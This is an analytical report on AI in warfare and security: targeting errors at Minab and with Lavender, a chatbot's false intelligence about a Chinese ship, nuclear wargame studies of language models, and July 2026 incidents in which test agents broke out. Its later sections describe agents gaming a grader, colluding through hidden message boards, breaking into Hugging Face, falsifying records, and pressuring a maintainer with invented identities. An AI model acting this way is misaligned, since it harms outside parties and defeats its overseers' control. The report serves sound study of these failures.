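| The 200 with the oldest records | 100 hours | 1 day | 10 days |
| 100, a tenth of the first day's targets | 50 hours | Half a day | 5 days |

By these figures, a team the size Central Command once had could have rechecked the whole list in a working week, while the one person left would have needed more than a month. Software could have helped that person by picking out the oldest records, which requires a date for each record but no AI.

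### The institutional and the machine readings

The institutional reading is that people failed to maintain a database, removed the staff who might have caught the error, and struck without checking the site again. Klare quotes a March New York Times report that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources took the same view. The Belgrade bombing supports this view because it involved almost the same mistake without AI. So does the age of the error, because the record had been wrong since about the time Project Maven began.

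The argument for blaming the AI is that Maven made it possible to attack far more targets than anyone could check. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that had not received adequate human supervision. If so, the system did more than display a record that officers would have used anyway. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues more broadly in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that targeting systems link several algorithms, each of which builds on the errors of the last. Five steps that are each 95% reliable would all be right only about 77% of the time, if their errors were independent. At Minab, however, the reported error was in the data before any algorithm used it.

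The base might well have been a target in a slower war too, because Trump had made Iran's navy a priority. But at a tenth of the pace, even the one remaining official could have rechecked a day's targets in a working week. More staff could have kept up with the actual pace, and the shortage was dangerous mainly because the pace was so fast. A slower pace or more staff might have prevented the strike, so it is misleading to treat the two readings as rivals.

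One part of the failure depends on AI. If staff expected Maven to notice stale intelligence, they had delegated a check to a system whose maker says it was not responsible for that check. This would be an error of omission in Skitka's sense, because staff would have taken the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong. A paper map wouldn't have encouraged that belief. An institution could still have prevented the error by telling staff what Maven did not check and naming someone to check it.

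### What has changed since

Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, and that the Pentagon has announced an AI agent programme that moves in this direction. Such a check might well have saved the school. It could also make people more confident that they don't need to check targets themselves, so the Pentagon would have to measure how many outdated records the new features miss.

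Pentagon policy has favoured wider use of Maven. Nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own budget. The Pentagon has since requested $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for Maven and a related system. By November, Palantir was promoting its software as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Hudson objects that no rule obliges the military to pause, audit its tools and explain itself publicly after grave civilian harm. Software companies often have such a rule, called an error budget, for much smaller problems. Once a service has failed more than an agreed amount, the company stops releasing new versions until it understands why. If a pause in the middle of a war would give the enemy time to recover, an army could suspend attacks on one kind of target, such as fixed sites with old records,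 and continue attacking others.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The software reportedly learned from data about known militants and scored other people by how closely they resembled them. The officers said the army approved the system after checking a sample of several hundred cases and finding that about 10% were wrong. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

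The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not everyone on the list was attacked. At 20 seconds each, one officer working 40 hours a week could have gone through all 37,000 names in about five weeks. The check would have caught a woman marked by mistake, but it would have passed almost every wrongly marked man. Spending longer on the same check wouldn't have helped much. Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment trusted AI less than human intelligence, but that caution protects people only if reviewers can tell which names are wrong.

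Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts choosing the same targets without Lavender, so the 10% can't show that Lavender was less accurate than they were. The officers also said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant. Commanders would have set that limit, and it would have applied even if Lavender had made no errors. Lavender's reported contribution was to supply enough names for the army to apply the limit thousands of times.

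### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Neither Minab nor Lavender shows whether AI targeting raises or lowers civilian deaths in general. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, tried to find out by studying the early use of Project Maven in Somalia, where the American military introduced the image-recognition software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept on 18 November, compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces in the two years before Maven's introduction with those in the two years after. The table takes its figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and adds deaths per strike.

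| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and deadlier strikes for about 19. The share of strikes with civilian casualties also rose, from one in seven to a little over one in five, but with so few strikes, that change could easily be chance.

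The American military had other reasons to strike more often. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The declaration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The looser rules therefore already applied during part of the "before" period.

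The strongest reason to doubt that Maven caused the rise is that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. If it stayed off for long, it can't have guided most of the 153 strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept accepts that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large sample.

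The counts are uncertain too. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so it seems to include weaker reports. The American military undercounted by far more than the new analysis may have overcounted. In early 2020 it acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, according to The Intercept (2020).

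Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either.

A single strike in Syria is better evidence that the technology can change who dies. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

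If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person wrongly judged it to be a threat. A test of Maven's accuracy would count the detection as a success, but without the software that person would probably not have assessed the vehicle at all.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crew of Air France Flight 447, who were short of practice because of automation.

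The Uber operator in Tempe partly fits the description. The operator pleaded guilty while the company faced no charge, but could have watched the road. Under Elish's idea, blame depends on how much control a person really had, including the time, information and authority to act differently, so not everyone who works with a machine is excused.

In Minab, the nearest person might be the officer who approved the target or the last member of the civilian-protection team. Neither could have rechecked a thousand sites in a day, and the officer may have had no way to see the analyst's 2019 note. The phrase "human error in wartime" could describe either a tired officer's slip or a defence secretary's decision to cut staff, but the two had very different amounts of control. The public can't tell which of them the review holds responsible, because it remains secret.

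Blaming the AI for bombing a school is also convenient for anyone who cut the staff, neglected the database or ordered a thousand strikes in a day. Palantir can blame the data, and the people who kept the data can blame officers who didn't verify it.

Resolving this requires a record of what the software displayed, who saw it and what they did next, and that record may not exist. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters later asked whether AI had played a part, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

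## Language models as advisers in international crises

At Minab, officers using targeting software worked from a record that people had failed to correct. In another case from the war with Iran, a chatbot reportedly produced the false information. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had taken this false claim from an AI chatbot.

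### The Chinese ship

Schuler (2026) summarizes CNN's account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and halted the operation.

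CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board. One called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". Officials could check whether the report was false, but the remark about war is a guess about how China would have reacted.

Nobody has publicly named the ship or the chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. That makes it hard to judge how bad the mistake was. A person might mistake an industrial pump for part of a uranium plant, but inventing a cargo from nothing would be a much stranger error.

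Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that it is also unclear how the error came to light. Officials re-examined the report, but nobody has said why. If the military always checks the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, its safeguard worked, though very late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended on luck, as it partly did with Petrov. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no joint guidelines for catching them.

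### Bad intelligence without AI

"Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating. Schneider runs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once a US Air Force intelligence officer. Schneider said bad officers don't tell colleagues how uncertain their sources are, or don't ask where the data came from. AI makes it much easier for such an officer to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

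Without using AI, the United States has made almost the same mistake about a Chinese ship. In 1993 it accused the Yinhe, a container ship bound for the Middle East, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, which waited at sea for about three weeks. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia then searched it and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to war.

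American intelligence on Iraq was a far more damaging failure. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the agencies' main judgments.

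One important source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence a made-up story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American analysts mostly worked from written accounts of his interviews, and almost 100 reports spread his claims through the government. Experts at the Energy Department disputed the claim that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but they were in the minority.

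In both the Iraq and 2026 ship cases, a weak claim gained authority as it passed through official reports. The Iraq failure did far more harm, even though many people had months to question the claims, which is good evidence that human review can fail badly without AI. But that failure required a determined liar, several agencies and a government inclined to believe the claims. In the ship case, one analyst with a chatbot apparently produced a convincing false report without meaning to deceive anyone.

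### The first simulations

Researchers have mostly studied the danger that a language model might advise a government to escalate a crisis. They test for this by giving models the role of a country's leader or adviser in a simulated conflict.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which language models ran eight invented countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five models tested showed some escalation. They took peaceful actions more often than hostile ones but occasionally used nuclear weapons, and escalation tended to be sudden and follow no reliable pattern.

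*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts playing the same game, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' responses broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed significantly when the scenario changed. Schneider worked on both studies.

Developers have since replaced these models, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models that found similar results. In the simulations, models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

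### The King's College London study

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on a tournament in which language models led rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

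The two invented countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union in about 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other a larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words without numbers.

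| Kind of option | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | A symbolic gesture of restraint; complete surrender |
| Return to positions before the crisis | 1 | |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | A formal protest; sanctions; all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals and threats, up to a first limited strike | 5 | A test explosion; a tactical strike on a military target |
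| Wider nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 4 | Several tactical strikes; a final warning |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Some instructions also pushed models towards nuclear weapons. One scenario included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". The simulation also gave each nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen, to imitate the confusion of war.

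No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. The models could tell their opponents that a move was unintended, but never did, and they treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Petrov, by contrast, prevented an escalation because he suspected that a machine had failed.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between scenarios. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Payne interprets this as restraint that gives way when defeat is close. That may be right, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the one that called for decisive nuclear action, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

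### What the 95% figure counts

The most widely quoted result is that nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21. Payne uses that percentage for two separate counts. The first is games in which both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. The second, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, is games in which at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher step on the list.

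That description is slightly too strong because two of the higher steps are only threats, so a model that threatened to destroy cities would count even if it had not used a nuclear weapon. Accidents also pushed some moves to a higher step. In the only game that stayed below limited use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond an announcement.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

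The 95% is also a share of games, not of decisions. Payne's table of opponents' responses lists 28 moves at or above limited nuclear use, but it covers only moves that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, adding 42, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%. Most of the models' decisions were therefore not nuclear strikes, though a single strike in a long game would still be a catastrophe.

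In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay objects that such abstract games offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. Keay ran more detailed simulations, including one of a war over Taiwan in 2030, and supplied the model with military doctrine and historical cases. Nuclear use tended to begin when a country was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay says exercises with human players had similar results, but the simulations drew on findings from those exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

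### How much depends on the question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In 76 scenarios about a crisis or war, the models had to recommend one of five courses of action, from no escalation to nuclear use. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended nuclear use itself in under 2%.

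*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found the opposite with a simpler test. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, nobody could retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Five of the models launched in most runs of every version, including those in which their side was already winning.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results varied enormously.

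| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move in a game that a launch is certain to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | A whole game that ends after 12–20 turns | Reached limited nuclear use or higher 8 times out of 8 |
| Payne, without a deadline | A whole game of up to 40 turns | Reached limited nuclear use or higher once out of 6 |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis written by experts | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

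Some of the difference comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. A game of Payne's average length included about 31 decisions. If each carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in the game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Most of the rest probably comes from the goals the models were given. Touchent's instructions left out civilians and morality and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

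Small changes in wording also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. The rate was 37% when it was told to write the analysis in Japanese and the rest of the prompt stayed in English. In Jensen's tests, the average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. That difference may partly reflect the two countries' real policies.

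These results show that it is risky to approve a model as an adviser after it passes only one test. A staff officer in a crisis might well mention a deadline or ask for a winning plan without knowing that this wording could change the advice. An organisation would have to test the model with the kinds of questions its own staff ask.

### Whether people escalate too

The studies by Payne, Touchent and Jensen can't show that models are more warlike than human leaders, because they didn't have people play the same games. A person told to win a board game might also launch. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students at American universities, in four exercises that included a crisis over Taiwan and a dispute over Greenland.

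The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of cases in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude had the largest increases in severity, and the students were somewhere in the middle. This shows that people can escalate in simulations too, but the comparison is based on just over 100 decisions by students, who may not behave like heads of government.

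Experienced officials have not behaved consistently in war games either. In Proud Prophet, an American exercise in 1983, the players' decisions led to a nuclear war that would have killed half a billion people, according to Paul Bracken, who took part. But Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of earlier Cold War games and found that American officials were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

People also know that nobody will die in a game, so they may take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. Fear restrained some leaders during the Cold War, and Payne suggests that models may lack an equivalent. No simulation can settle this, because it cannot show how the same people and models would behave when the danger is real.

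### How advice reaches leaders who did not ask for it

In the ship case, an analyst asked a chatbot about a manifest, and commanders then acted on what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, without anyone having to ask the chatbot whether to board the ship. The case is a good answer to the common objection that none of this matters because no leader would ask a chatbot whether to go to war. Singer argues, as described earlier, that leaders will keep that decision for themselves, but the case doesn't count against his wider view that AI can lead people into war through miscalculation.

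Analysts have used such tools for years. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarised public information and answered questions. The CIA's chief technology officer advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. A commander can't follow that advice without knowing that someone used a model, which is why Shanahan wants officials to disclose it.

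In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) predicted that AI would influence decisions to go to war mainly in two ways. Automated defences could start a conflict themselves, and decision-support systems could shape what people decide. Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons address the first danger much better than the second. In the ship case, people wrote the question, circulated the report and ordered the operation, so a rule requiring human control would not have changed what happened.

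The simulations measure whether a model recommends force, but the chatbot's reported error in this case was a false statement of fact. A model that never recommended escalation could still cause a crisis by misidentifying a cargo, even if careful people made a reasonable decision based on its report. A more relevant experiment would give officers both true and false AI-written reports and count how many false ones they noticed before acting.

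A simple rule might have prevented the ship incident by requiring analysts to attach the supporting document to any statement from a model, and a second person to read that document before forces moved. If the chatbot had invented the cargo, analysts would have had no document to attach.

### How a machine's falsehood differs from a person's

Schneier and Sanders noted that people will often admit to not knowing something, whereas a language model can produce errors worded with full confidence. Erskine and Miller's explanation is that such models "always make things up", because they predict likely words and are not designed to seek truth. That is too sweeping for current systems, which can search for documents and check calculations, but it helps explain why good writing is weak evidence that a model's answer is right.

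Chatbots can also make users more confident in their mistakes. Defense One described a Princeton paper from February 2026 in which a popular chatbot increased people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI probably made this worse, because the standard format led others to assume the report had been through the usual checks.

A chatbot's false claim can be hard to trace to a source. Investigators traced the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories to an informant code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. When a chatbot combines intercepts with public data, the crucial claim may not appear in any of them, and the chatbot's explanation of its answer may also be a plausible invention. However, software can record the exact question, the documents it used and its answer. Few people could reconstruct their own reasoning so precisely,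 but the record helps only if the organisation keeps it and somebody reads it.

Correlated failure is a danger here too, because agencies that use the same model may produce reports that share an error but seem to confirm each other. Suppose that a chatbot misidentifies 5% of suspicious cargoes. If a second agency uses a separate method that is also wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 0.25% of cases. If the second agency instead asks the same chatbot, which repeats its mistake 60% of the time, both will be wrong in 3% of cases, or 12 times as often.

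People can also create false confirmation, as they did by repeating Curveball's story in report after report. And a model may give different users different answers. In Jensen's crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some answers but not others. Those questions asked for recommendations, so answers to factual questions might be more or less consistent.

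Asking a model the same question several times can therefore expose an unstable answer, but not an error that the model makes every time. Jensen and colleagues found that Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often. An officer who reads the ship's manifest can make mistakes too, but is much less likely to make the same ones as the chatbot, so the officer's agreement is stronger evidence than a second answer from the chatbot.

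## AI agents that acted outside their instructions

The analyst in the ship case passed on a chatbot's false answer. In two separate tests in July 2026, however, AI agents took harmful steps nobody had asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

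Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. From 7 July, OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on isolated computer environments to contain the agents. KQED points out that the models' instructions to hack did not include breaking into another company's servers.

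*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

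The trouble began with tasks that seem to have been unsolvable. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automated marker would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the marker worked, so that they could get around the check they expected.

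By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, agents set off an alarm by taking control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, and the next day the company realized that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

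### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. In 97 cases the reasoning included the aim of getting information about the marker, in 89 it included the aim of getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and in 21 it mentioned helping other agents. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

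Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third objected when another agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, because that would mean manipulating a real person, and the other agent dropped the idea. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

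The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the tally of motives. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show what caused its behaviour.

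### The British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour.

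These figures are not enough to estimate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The attempts were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their filters, and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some attempts, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

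Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of its persistence with the task. When AISI published its report in August, it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. Deceiving a maintainer it believed was fictional would be a different kind of error from knowingly deceiving a real person. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely.

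### Who or what failed

In Robodebt, the software applied the rule officials had given it, and at Minab, people decided what to attack. In the July 2026 case, no person chose the harmful means. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw, but they searched for another way to succeed.

Some agents also tried to hide what they were doing. Many of OpenAI's agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions, mostly to fool the automated marker and rarely to fool people. An ordinary error, such as a taxi misjudging a flood, involves no attempt at concealment. In the estimate of expected harm at the start of this account, the share of errors caught depended only on the reviewer. If the machine works to avoid detection, that share can fall even when the reviewer is as careful as before.

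OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents doing the same kind of thing, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed a shared system, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents started a new message board the next day. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

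OpenAI's training had also contributed to the behaviour. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also unintentionally rewarded the model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and both became more common as training went on. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the test.

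California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents" and refused to "pass off the blame to machines". The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

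Some evidence supports that reply. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If all of them have the problem, one company's culture can't be the whole explanation, though competition might push them all to take similar risks.

Competition is a less convincing explanation for the British incident, because AISI doesn't sell AI. AISI allowed internet access because such tests commonly did and because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

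Carelessness contributed to four other incidents, which Anthropic found. A company that built Anthropic's tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. American officers had faced the opposite problem in 1979, when an exercise looked like a real attack.

Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented both July incidents. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or stopped the tests in June, and AISI could have restricted internet access and watched the agents as they worked. These are institutional remedies, but an organisation would only think of them if it expected its software to look for harmful shortcuts. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with safety training needed to be told not to deceive real people. OpenAI has less excuse, since its staff had already seen agents break out.

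### Comparison with a dishonest employee

People also cheat when their targets are impossible. Between 2011 and 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over accounts that customers had never asked for. Managers had set sales targets that many staff couldn't meet honestly, and the practice spread through the branches. The employees knew that what they were doing was wrong, as many of OpenAI's agents seem to have known, and better management could have prevented it.

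Comparing AI agents to human employees is a fair way to explain why an agent might cheat on a hopeless task, and why "peers doing it" might persuade it to continue. The comparison is less useful for estimating the danger, because a company can run far more agents than it employs people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a serious breach during a project.

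| Workers | Chance for each worker | Chance that at least one starts a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 employees | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 agents | 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 20,000 agents with safeguards that cut the risk 100-fold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |

Agents that are individually no worse than employees can therefore be much more dangerous as a group. The table also shows why OpenAI's decision to test without its usual safeguards mattered so much. In practice the risks would not be independent, since copies of one model given similar tasks tend to produce similar plans.

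The agents also acted quickly. The fake accounts at Wells Fargo built up over years, which gave managers time to notice. On 11 July, the agents went from first extracting data from a Hugging Face server to spreading through the company's systems in about 11 hours. Someone who checked their work once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

The comparison with dishonest employees fails most clearly on whether colleagues will go along. An employee who wants help with wrongdoing has to approach people with different consciences, loyalties and fears, any of whom might report it. Some Wells Fargo staff did call the bank's ethics line. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% joined in and none told a human. They were mostly copies of one model, so what persuaded one was likely to persuade the others. Unlike faulty taxis in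 a fleet, which share software but make the same mistake separately, these agents built on one another's discoveries.

Copies have advantages too. OpenAI could shut down every copy of the research model within days, and a tester can put a model through the same situation again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with an employee. If a company finds a way to train the tendency out of a model, the improvement reaches all the copies.

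Human hackers have also done much more damage. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. The July incidents show that an organisation can attack a stranger without anyone in it wanting to, which is very unlikely with human staff, though the incidents don't show that AI agents are worse than human criminals. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, described the break-in on the blog Planned Obsolescence as a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one people will get.

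### Armies and the ability to refuse

AI copies that all go along with one another would be more dangerous in an army. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that today's armed forces are protected from a catastrophic order because many people have to carry it out. Officers at several ranks turn an order such as "take this island" into increasingly specific instructions. They normally obey, because the force couldn't function otherwise. But they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is clearly unlawful.

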